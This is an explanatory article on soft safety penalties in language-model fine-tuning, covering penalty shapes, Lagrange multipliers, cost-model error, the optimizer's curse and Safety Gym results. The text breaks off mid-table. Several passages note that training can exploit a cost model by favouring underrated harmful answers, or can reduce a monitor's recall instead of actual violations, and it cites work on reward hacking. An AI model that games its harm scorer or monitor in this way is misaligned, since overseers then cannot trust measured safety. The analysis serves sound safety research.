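# Soft safety penalties in fine-tuning: how well they hold a model to a limit

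## What a soft safety penalty is

A soft safety penalty is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's training reward when an automatic scorer rates one of its outputs as harmful. It discourages harmful outputs without forbidding them. Developers use these penalties during fine-tuning, when they further train a model that already writes fluent text to behave as they want. How much protection the penalty gives depends on its size and shape, and on how well the scorer recognises harm.

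### Fine-tuning with a reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer 1, with score $r_1$, to answer 2, with score $r_2$, is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Finally, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

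A single score of this kind mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two can conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. They had people rank responses separately on each quality and trained a separate cost model, which learns from human labels to give each response a harm score $c(x,y)$. The measured cost is the score used in training, and the true cost is the harm that careful human judgement would find.

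With both scorers in hand, a designer can write the aim as a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's responses to them, and $d$ is the limit, the largest cost the designer allows.

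### From a limit to a price

Standard training software raises or lowers one number, and the constrained problem has two. The simplest fix is to move the harm score into the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)]$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of measured harm. With $\lambda = 2$, an answer that scores 3 points higher on helpfulness and 1 point higher on harm than another answer still gets 1 more point of reward.

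This formula does not include the limit, $d$. Textbook derivations keep it by writing the penalty as $\lambda(c-d)$, but for a fixed $\lambda$ the extra $\lambda d$ is a constant and doesn't change which policy is best. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra reward offsets each unit of harm, so two designers with limits of 0.1 and 0.5 who pick the same weight will train the same model.

*OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system for catching mistakes in optimisation problems that language models write, treats replacing a strict rule with a penalty as an error. The requirement becomes a preference, which a plan may violate if it accepts the penalty. In the paper's example, the stock in a chemical plant's tank must never fall below a safety line. If the planner penalises a shortfall instead of forbidding it, and sets the penalty too low, the cheapest plan may let the stock fall below that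 line in some periods.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, raise the same objection for neural networks. They argue that a weight fixes a trade-off and only indirectly determines the level of harm. They trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, so none hit the 70% target. They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires a full training run. They also show that in some problems no fixed weight works, because the best penalised solution jumps from far above the limit to far below it as the weight grows.

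Ramirez and colleagues also complain that a soft penalty weakens accountability. Raising a limit from zero to 1% is a visible decision, but lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning, even if the model then gives a few unsafe answers in exchange for being slightly more helpful. They accept that a penalty suits a mere preference, or a rough proxy with no clear threshold. Much of what harm scores cover, such as a slightly rude answer, probably fits that description, but working instructions for a weapon do not.

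### Penalty shapes and adjustable weights

The formula above uses a linear penalty. Two other shapes are common, and both keep $d$ in the formula:

- The linear penalty, $\lambda c$, charges for all measured harm, including harm below the limit.
- The hinge penalty, $\lambda \max(c-d,\,0)$, is zero up to the limit and grows in proportion to the excess above it.
- The quadratic penalty, $\lambda \max(c-d,\,0)^2$, is also zero up to the limit but grows with the square of the excess.

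Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism penalties that apply only to violations. Even among these, the hinge and quadratic penalties differ most just above the limit. An excess of 0.1 adds a penalty of $0.1\lambda$ under the hinge and only $0.01\lambda$ under the quadratic, so the quadratic penalizes small violations lightly even at a high weight. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), a paper on editing the facts stored in language models, proves that under a quadratic penalty on unwanted change, the remaining change is at most a constant divided by the square root of the weight. This guarantees zero unwanted change only as the weight grows without bound.

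The hinge has a different weakness because it adds no penalty until the model crosses the limit. *Safety Game* (2025), which steers a trained model's answers without retraining it, replaces the hinge with a smooth S-shaped curve that starts to rise shortly before the limit. The drawback is that the curve allows some slight violations. It also levels off, so once the risk is well above the limit, further risk adds almost nothing to the penalty.

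A designer who wants the limit back can let the weight move. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the training procedure raises while measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers while the model meets it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{c} - d)\big)$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the current estimate of average measured cost and $\eta$ is a step size. With a limit of 0.1, a measured average of 0.3 and a step size of 0.5, the weight goes up by 0.1. A fixed weight is the special case $\eta = 0$. In the 70% experiment, this rule hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which works with models that handle images as well as text, instead updates the logarithm of the weight, which keeps the weight above zero. It takes $\bar{c}$ from a moving average of the cost model's scores.

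Most RLHF objectives contain one more penalty, which has nothing to do with harm as such. The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler) charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before the reward step:

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined a reward model learned from human labels with this penalty for moving away from the reference model. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a training framework, says the penalty is meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, where outputs score highly without being correspondingly good. Staying close to the reference does not show that a model is safe, because the reference may itself be unsafe. In *Every Sample Counts* (2026), Hounie, Boero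 and Ribeiro keep their model near a reference that is helpful but unsafe, and impose the safety requirement separately.

The KL penalty does make it possible to say exactly how soft a soft penalty is. With a linear harm penalty, the best policy has a closed form, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

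Each extra unit of measured harm divides a response's relative probability by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$, which is about 55 when $\lambda$ is four times $\beta$. No finite $\lambda$ reduces the probability to zero, and a high enough reward cancels the reduction.

Chittepu and colleagues also prove that under this policy the expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. If the limit is binding, meaning that a model optimised without it would exceed it, the right weight makes expected measured cost equal exactly $d$. They call this weight a shadow price for harm. If the limit is not binding, the right weight is zero. In their experiments, they leave the language model unchanged, draw several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. Weights below the calibrated value led to costs above the limit, and weights above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

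### Thresholds, averages and single answers

The limit $d$ applies to cost, which is averaged over responses. It is easily confused with a classification threshold, the score above which a classifier flags a single response. Dai and colleagues classify a response as harmful if its score is above zero. Two responses with scores of −3 and +1 have an average of −1, which meets a limit of zero even though the second is classified as harmful.

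Two rates describe how well a flagging system works. Recall is the share of violations that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises both. The same rates apply to any monitor, whether a classifier, a probe on a network's internal activations or a second language model acting as a judge.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are violations, and the monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 9 violations and about 50 acceptable responses, or about 59 in all. If training halves the number of violations, the flags fall to about 54. If training instead halves the monitor's recall while all 10 violations continue, the flags also fall to about 54, so a penalty on flags rewards both changes about equally.

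The example with scores of −3 and +1 also shows how an average constraint, which limits the mean cost over all prompts and responses, differs from a pointwise constraint, which each example must meet separately. Dai and colleagues first formulated the pointwise version, which requires every response to have a cost at or below zero. They then replaced it with an average because guaranteeing safety for all possible responses is hard with reinforcement learning. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also switch to an average for much the same reason.

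Averaging is convenient, but it gives little weight to rare or difficult prompts. Hounie and colleagues therefore give every training example its own multiplier instead of using one for the whole dataset. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) instead apply a hinge to the average cost. They warn that enforcing the limit on every response would make training brittle, since the worst violation would dominate it.

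### How the measurement goes wrong

All of these methods act on measured cost, which can depart from true cost in three ways.

Safety labels are noisy because people disagree about what is harmful. Du and colleagues model this by treating each human label as a random draw. The chance of an "unsafe" label rises smoothly with the response's true cost and is 50% exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Collecting repeated labels averages out this noise, but it doesn't correct a labelling rule that differs from what the designer meant. For example, Pandit and colleagues label any content that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, and another developer might not.

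A cost model also errs on outputs unlike those it learned from. Pandit and colleagues report that the cost model from Safe RLHF gave an "unsafe" score of 0.80 to an answer that told a novelist nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, so the character should call a locksmith or wait. It scored a flat refusal at 0.70, apparently because the refusal contained words like "dangerous". They add that harmful answers can pass if they avoid such keywords, which is the more worrying error. Pandit and colleagues developed a rival cost model and chose these examples themselves, so the examples show that the errors occur but give little evidence of how often.

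Fine-tuning makes this problem harder because it changes the outputs the cost model must score. Training raises the probability of any response with high reward and low measured cost, including harmful responses that the cost model underrates. Du and colleagues prove an error bound in which some terms depend on how well the comparison data cover the responses of the newly trained models. Where coverage is poor, the violation can be large.

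The measured effect of a penalty can depend heavily on the scorer. When Chittepu and colleagues scored the selected answers with published reward and cost models, the answers were rated clearly less harmful as the penalty weight rose from zero. When they used GPT-4o-mini to score answers to the same 1,024 test prompts, harmlessness hardly changed with the weight. They attribute the discrepancy to GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, and they recommend trusting the specialised models. They may be right, but the same result would be expected if part of the improvement appeared only in the scores from one family of cost models. Without careful human ratings, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

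The remaining source of error is the finite sample. The limit applies to an average score, which a training run estimates from a batch of responses. For 64 responses whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean is 0.125, so a model can seem to meet or break a limit of 0.1 by chance. Halving the error takes four times as many responses. Ramirez and colleagues note that multipliers fluctuate when they follow such noisy estimates, and that a model which meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data. More samples from the same source do not help if users send different prompts. For that case, Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using one of the higher resulting weights, though they offer no proof that this works.

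Any model trained with a soft penalty therefore raises three questions. The first is whether it meets the limit on true cost as well as on measured cost. The second is whether it settles well below the limit, close to it or above it. The third is who would notice if it violated the limit in a way that the cost model misses.

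## Where an optimised model settles: a worked calculation

The shape of the penalty and how accurately the cost model measures harm mostly determine whether a trained model ends up below, on or above its limit. A problem with one variable can show both effects.

Suppose a user asks about a hazardous chemical, and training adjusts only how much detail the model gives. Call this level of detail $x$, from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (everything the model knows). Extra detail helps less and less as $x$ grows, and does more and more harm:

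$$\text{helpfulness} = 2x - x^2, \qquad \text{harm} = x^2, \qquad d = 0.25$$

Helpfulness rises until $x = 1$, so without a penalty the model settles there, with a harm of 1, four times the limit. Harm is $x^2$, so the limit of 0.25 rules out any $x$ above 0.5. Helpfulness is still rising at 0.5, so the best allowed choice is $x = 0.5$, with a helpfulness of 0.75.

The Lagrange multiplier is the ratio of the helpfulness slope to the harm slope. At $x = 0.5$, extra detail adds helpfulness at a rate of $2 - 2x = 1$ and harm at a rate of $2x = 1$, so the multiplier is 1. This means that preventing one more unit of harm lowers helpfulness by about one unit. If the designer raised the limit from 0.25 to 0.26, the best achievable helpfulness would rise by about 0.01.

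### Three penalties on the same problem

With a linear penalty, training maximises $2x - x^2 - \lambda x^2$. Setting the slope $2 - 2x - 2\lambda x$ to zero gives $x = 1/(1+\lambda)$. Harm therefore falls smoothly as the weight $\lambda$ rises, and the model settles exactly at the limit only when $\lambda = 1$.

The hinge penalty replaces $\lambda x^2$ with $\lambda \max(x^2 - 0.25,\, 0)$. Below the limit the penalty is zero, so adding detail always raises the objective. Just above the limit, the slope of the objective is $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is at least 1, exceeding the limit lowers the objective, so the best choice is $x = 0.5$. If $\lambda$ is less than 1, the best choice is above the limit, at the same $x$ as under the linear penalty.

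The quadratic penalty, written here as $(\rho/2)\max(x^2 - 0.25,\, 0)^2$, has zero slope at the limit itself. Helpfulness has a slope of 1 there, so a small step over the limit pays at any finite weight $\rho$. The model stops where

$$2 - 2x = 2\rho x\,(x^2 - 0.25)$$

which has no tidy solution but is easy to solve numerically.

| Penalty | Weight | Detail $x$ | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
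| Linear | $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| Linear | $\lambda = 1$ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Linear | $\lambda = 3$ | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.438 |
| Hinge | $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.889 |
| Hinge | $\lambda = 1$ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Hinge | $\lambda = 3$ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Quadratic | $\rho = 10$ | 0.570 | 0.325 | 0.815 |
| Quadratic | $\rho = 100$ | 0.510 | 0.260 | 0.759 |

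*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of an optimisation textbook, gives the general result behind the last two rows. As the weight of a quadratic penalty grows, the weight times the remaining violation approaches the multiplier. The excess here should therefore be roughly the multiplier divided by the weight, which is 0.01 at $\rho = 100$, and the actual excess is 0.0096.

A very large $\rho$ would make the excess negligible but, according to the chapter, would also make the problem hard to solve numerically. In the example, the second derivative of the penalised reward just above the limit is about $-(2 + \rho)$, so simple gradient steps there are stable only for step sizes below about $2/(2+\rho)$. This bound is about 0.02 at $\rho = 100$ and 0.0002 at $\rho = 10{,}000$, and steps that small make progress very slow everywhere else.

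### Why the best model lies on the boundary

The best allowed choice sat exactly on the limit. In general, when a limit is binding, the best allowed policy has a cost equal to the limit.

For example, $x = 0.4$ is not the best allowed choice. Its harm is 0.16, which is below the limit, and its helpfulness is 0.64. If the model instead answers with $x = 0.4$ nine times in ten and with the unrestricted $x = 1$ once in ten, average harm becomes $0.9 \times 0.16 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.244$, which still meets the limit, and average helpfulness rises to 0.676.

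The same argument applies to any policy with unused allowance, as long as the unrestricted policy earns more reward. Average reward and average cost change linearly with the unrestricted policy's share of the mixture, so a small enough share raises reward without breaking the limit. The argument still holds with a KL penalty in the objective, because the mixture's KL penalty is never larger than the weighted average of the two policies' penalties.

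The argument assumes that the model can represent the mixture and that training can find it. The first assumption is fairly mild, because a language model already samples its answers, but the second may fail in real networks.

### When a hinge penalty is exact

A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the penalised problem the same solution as the constrained one. The hinge is exact in the example. More generally, *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* states that, under standard assumptions, any weight above the largest multiplier makes the constrained solution a local optimum of the penalised problem. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the multiplier precisely. Pandit and colleagues apply this theory to language models and prove a bound on how far a fixed hinge penalty lets average cost exceed the limit.

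*An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces the idea of exact penalties to papers by Eremin in 1966 and Zangwill in 1967. It also shows that a finite exact weight exists only if the problem is "calm", which roughly means that relaxing the limit slightly can improve the objective by no more than a fixed multiple of the relaxation.

In the chemical example, no finite hinge weight can enforce a limit of zero. For a limit $d$, the multiplier is $1/\sqrt{d} - 1$. This is 1 when the limit is 0.25, 9 when it is 0.01 and 99 when it is 0.0001, and it grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. At a limit of zero, the hinge is the same as the linear penalty and leaves $x = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which is above zero at every finite weight. This happens because the first small amount of detail adds a lot of helpfulness and almost no harm. Not every problem behaves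 this way, but the example shows that a hinge weight that enforces a loose limit may fail to enforce a strict one.

Exactness also describes only the best solution, and training may not settle there. The hinge's slope changes abruptly at the limit, and Burke notes that this lack of smoothness had long made exact penalties controversial as practical algorithms. With $\lambda = 3$ and a step size of 0.05, one gradient step takes the model from $x = 0.49$ to 0.541, where harm is 0.293, and the next takes it back to about 0.425. With $\lambda = 20$, the second step would take it to a refusal. Once the weight exceeds the multiplier, increasing it further leaves the best solution unchanged but makes these jumps larger, though a smaller step size reduces them.

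### Errors in the measured cost

So far, measured harm and true harm have been the same. Now suppose the cost model registers only 80% of the harm, so its score is $0.8x^2$. A hinge with enough weight stops the optimised model when $0.8x^2 = 0.25$. True harm is then $x^2 = 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125$, which is 25% above the limit.

Tightening the training limit to 0.2 lowers the true harm to 0.25, the solution of $0.8x^2 = 0.2$ for $x^2$. Raising the hinge weight doesn't help, because the model already meets the limit as measured. With a linear penalty, the designer could instead raise the weight from 1 to 1.25. Both corrections require knowing that the scorer misses 20% of the harm.

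The shortfall may also vary between kinds of answer. Suppose a second style of answer is as helpful and as harmful as the first at each level of detail, but the cost model registers only 40% of its harm. The optimised model will use that style, because it allows more detail under the same measured limit. True harm rises to $0.25/0.4 = 0.625$. How well the limit holds after optimisation therefore depends on how accurately the cost model scores the answers that training favours, which can be much less accurately than it scores answers on average.

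Suppose instead that the error is random, so the measured average equals the true average plus an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If training brings the measured average to exactly the limit of 0.25, the true average is above the limit whenever the error is negative, which happens half the time. The same error would rarely matter for a model well inside its limit, because the error would usually be smaller than the remaining margin.

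*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar rough figure of 50% for violations when a constraint holds only on average. That figure describes random variation between individual runs in robotics and engineering. It also depends on the constrained quantity being spread evenly around its average. If one answer in 100 has a harm of 25 and the rest have none, the average is 0.25 but only 1% of answers exceed it.

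The usual protection is a safety margin. If the error in the average follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a designer can train to the stricter limit

$$d_{\text{train}} = d - 1.645\,\sigma$$

The true average then exceeds $d$ only if the error is more than 1.645 standard deviations below zero, which has a 5% probability. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the training limit is 0.217 and helpfulness falls from 0.75 to about 0.715. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the training limit is about 0.086 and helpfulness falls to 0.50, so poor measurement can reduce helpfulness by a third. High-confidence safe RLHF combines a margin of this kind with a test on held-out data.

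A margin sized for random error may not also cover bias. If the scorer also misses 20% of harm, a training limit of 0.217 allows a true harm of 0.271, which puts the model over the intended limit again.

### Choosing by measured cost makes the error worse

The 5% calculation assumes that the developer measures one model and that the error doesn't affect which model is measured. Developers usually compare many models, and each training step compares many responses, so selection favours the candidates whose harm the scorer underestimates.

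*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed the equivalent problem for business decisions. An analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated. Similarly, when a developer picks the option with the lowest harm score, its true harm tends to be higher than measured.

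*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, restated here for costs. Let $A$ be the model with the lowest measured cost and $B$ the model with the lowest true cost. The true cost of $A$ is at least that of $B$, and its measured cost is at most that of $B$. The underestimate (true cost minus measured cost) is therefore at least as large for $A$ as for $B$. The choice of $B$ does not depend on the measurements, so its underestimate averages zero, and the average underestimate for $A$ is zero or more.

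The effect grows with the number of candidates. For options of equal true value with independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler found an average disappointment of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. With 30 options it is about 2.04, more than the 1.645 in the margin above. If a developer picks the lowest-scoring of 30 equally harmful models, and it only just meets the tightened limit, its true level of harm is typically about 0.4 standard deviations above the real limit.

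The probability of a false pass also grows quickly with the number of models tested. A model whose true cost is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of meeting the tightened limit by luck. With ten such models and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. With 30, it is 79%.

Average disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, because then the choice depends only on error. Real differences between the options reduce it, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the corrected figure is 0.21.

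Shared errors also weaken the curse. If a cost model underestimates every candidate's cost by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and selection leaves the error the same size. Selection makes the error worse when it varies between candidates, for example because some contain a phrase that the cost model scores wrongly.

The direction of the effect carries over to fine-tuning, but these figures don't apply directly. Fine-tuning selects among far more than 30 responses, which are not independent and whose errors are not exactly normally distributed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a simpler procedure, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As selection becomes stronger, true reward can rise and then fall. The paper argues that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of such procedures and proposes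 limiting how strong selection gets, to stop before the decline.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the analyst expected beforehand. Suppose the analyst expects from experience that models of a certain kind have true costs around 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation. The analyst would then adjust a measured cost of 0.22 to 0.26, which is halfway to the expected 0.30 and above the limit. This removes the curse if the prior expectations are right. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get those expectations, and for a new kind of model there may be no good answer.

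### When the model stays away from the boundary

A trained model can also stop well short of its limit, for at least three reasons.

If $d$ were 1 or more in the example, the limit would not bind, because even the unrestricted model would comply. The multiplier would then be zero and a hinge penalty would have no effect. A linear penalty would still reduce detail unnecessarily. With $\lambda = 1$, it would hold the model at $x = 0.5$ and reduce helpfulness by a quarter.

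A KL penalty may hold the model back before it reaches the limit. As a simple stand-in, subtract $\kappa(x - 0.2)^2$ from the reward, where 0.2 is the level of detail in the reference model. Ignoring the limit, the best choice is now

$$x = \frac{1 + 0.2\kappa}{1 + \kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ this is 0.6, so the limit still binds. With $\kappa = 2$ it is 0.467 and harm is 0.218, so the model stays inside the limit without any harm penalty. The KL penalty has the opposite effect if the reference model is unsafe. With a reference level of 0.8 and $\kappa = 2$, it pulls the model towards more detail and raises the hinge weight needed to hold the model at the limit from 1 to 2.2.

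Training may also stop early. A model that starts from a refusal and takes gradient steps of size 0.05 reaches only $x = 0.34$ after four steps, where harm is 0.12. Stopping early does not by itself keep a model within the limit, since a model that starts above the limit may still be above it when training ends. In the classification experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, where the average had to reach 70%, the successful runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83. The slowest runs with an adjustable weight ended with multipliers of only 0.20 to 1.63 and averages between 50% and 60%.

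### Constraints or penalties

Several kinds of penalty can reach the right answer in the example, but Ramirez and colleagues think the choice between them matters a good deal. They argue that if a requirement is non-negotiable, developers should write it as a constraint and use a method that targets the limit, such as an adjustable multiplier, instead of a fixed weight on the whole cost.

They also argue that some problems have no suitable fixed weight. In their example, training must minimise $\cos x$, with $x$ between 0° and 90°, while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°. A linear penalty with a weight below 1 gives 90°, far over the limit. A weight above 1 gives 0°, which satisfies the limit but leaves $\cos x$ higher than necessary. A hinge penalty solves this problem at any weight above about 1.73, which supports their decision to exempt penalties on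 the violation itself.

They also argue that penalty weights take too many training runs to tune. To make a small image classifier use at most about half of its connections, they had to train it seven times with different penalty weights before the result came within one percentage point of the target. Earlier work had met such a target in a single run with a constrained method. An adjustable multiplier added about 5% to training time in one of their experiments and under 2% in another. Penalty weights chosen for one problem also tend not to transfer to the next, because they depend on the scales of the reward and the penalised quantity, whereas a limit keeps its meaning.

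However, the experiments are small. The 70% task used 400 artificial data points and a linear classifier. The constrained method reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. In the image task, missing the target made little difference to training accuracy. A network with only 25% of its connections scored 99.97%, compared with 99.99% for the one near the target. Neither task involves a learned reward model or a language model, so the experiments illustrate the argument but do not establish how much developers would gain in RLHF.

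The case for fixed penalties is mainly practical. A developer can use ordinary training software and a familiar optimiser, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge. Even in their own cosine example, the basic multiplier update fails, and they need a damped version to reach 30°. They say constrained methods don't yet work reliably without tuning.

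Peng and colleagues explain the instability by comparing training to a controller like a thermostat. A quadratic penalty reacts to the current violation, so a small weight leaves a permanent error and a large one causes oscillation. A multiplier adds up past violations, which removes the permanent error, but it can grow too large while the model is still unsafe and may then fall very slowly. If the required probability of safety is 99.9%, even a perfectly safe policy beats the target by only 0.1 percentage points, so each update lowers the multiplier very little and the policy stays too cautious in the meantime. Peng and colleagues respond to both current and past violations, and slow the multiplier's growth when violations are large.

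Pandit and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They object to multipliers because the theoretical guarantees apply to an average over training iterations, and an average of many large models is impractical to deploy. Their fixed hinge penalty avoids this problem and most of the objections to fixed weights.

For a firm requirement, a hinge or a multiplier seems the better choice, provided that the designer trusts the measurement. If the measurement misses some harm, a model held exactly at the measured limit will exceed that limit in true harm. With the scorer that misses 20% of harm, a multiplier gives a true harm of 0.3125. The linear penalty of weight 3 gives only 0.087, because it keeps the model far enough below the limit to offset the error. A developer who switches from the linear penalty to a multiplier gains a lot of helpfulness but loses this unstated safety margin,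 so the new training limit needs an explicit margin.

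## Simulated robots with a budget for hazards

Researchers tried these penalties on simulated robots before applying them to language models. A simulator records every violation, so the measured total is accurate. Any gap between a robot's final total and its limit therefore comes from the training method or chance.

### The Safety Gym benchmark

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated courses in which a robot must complete a task while avoiding hazards. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes 18 courses with safety costs. In one of the simplest, PointGoal1, a small robot that can turn and drive earns reward for moving towards a goal. Each time the robot reaches the goal, the goal moves somewhere else. Circles on the floor mark the hazards. They don't block the robot, so it can take a shortcut through them.

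Each time step spent in a hazard adds 1 to the cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit on average cost is 25, so the robot may spend an average of up to 2.5% of its time in hazards. The layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

Ray and colleagues trained robots with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, first without any safety term and then with a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty weight from scratch at every update. The table averages their results over all 18 courses, with three training runs per course. Excess cost is the amount above the limit, and both columns are relative to PPO without a safety term.

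| Method | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety term | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no safety term | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 |

Suppose the unconstrained robot averages 65 hazard steps per episode, 40 over the limit of 25. An excess of 0.026 then means an average of about 26 steps, and an excess of 0.593 means about 49. The multiplier methods came close to meeting the limit, and CPO did not. The measure counts any average below 25 as zero excess, so it can't show how many robots settled well inside the limit.

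The multiplier methods also earned at least two-thirds less reward than unconstrained PPO. Part of the loss came from robots that learned almost nothing, and a robot that barely moves can easily avoid hazards. On the courses for a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned essentially no reward, and the TRPO version earned 5% of what unconstrained PPO earned.

### Fixed penalties on robots

Safety Gym's published comparison did not include a fixed penalty, but an earlier comparison in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) did. A simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and was penalized for leaving a safe area narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot left the safe area very often. With a weight of 5, it rarely left but never learned to earn any reward.

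Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints*, found a similar jump in a planning problem. A simulated point had to reach a goal, and a forbidden disk blocked the lane that led there. The planner could avoid the disk by leaving the lane, but crossing the disk and leaving the lane both carried penalties, with a single weight applied to both. At every weight tested from 0.05 to 2, the point reached the goal and crossed the disk in all 20 runs. At a weight of 5, it crossed the disk in only 3 runs but reached the goal in only 2.

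OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) compares a fixed penalty weight to a fixed fine for each collision by a self-driving car. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines.

### CPO and its tightened cost

CPO solves a small constrained optimization problem at each training update. It uses recent episodes to estimate how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost. It picks the change with the highest estimated reward among those that keep estimated cost within the limit $d$ and the new policy within a KL distance $\delta$ of the current one.

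The estimates are reliable only near the current policy, so an update can still break the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the new policy's cost:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J_C$ is expected total cost, with each later step discounted by a factor $\gamma$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any situation, caused by the new policy's choice of action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound allows a cost 140 above the limit. If each unsafe step costs 1, total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out for these values.

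Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin. They trained a second model to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added this probability to the cost:

$$C^+ = C + \Delta$$

CPO then applied the limit to $C^+$. If a robot spends 20 steps in unsafe states and the predicted probabilities add another 5, its true cost is 20 but its tightened cost is 25. The margin grows the more often the robot comes close to danger. It also gives the training algorithm a signal before a violation, when the original cost is still zero.

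In the two simplest tasks, CPO brought the constrained cost almost exactly to the limit, as the boundary argument predicts. The tightened cost offset nearly all of the remaining error in true cost, though CPO nearly met the limit even without it.

Ray and colleagues left out this failure predictor when they tested CPO in Safety Gym, so their version had no margin. The omission may explain some of CPO's overshoot of the limit, but probably not most of it, because CPO had done well without the predictor in 2017. Ray and colleagues attribute the result to approximation errors on harder courses.

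### Why a multiplier overshoots

The multiplier update adds up past errors, a method engineers call integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that integral control tends to oscillate.

An invented example shows why. The limit is 25, the step size is 0.01 and the weight starts at zero. The last column, explained below, includes a term for the current excess.

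| Update | Cost | Excess | Multiplier | Multiplier plus current excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 40 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 55 | 30 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
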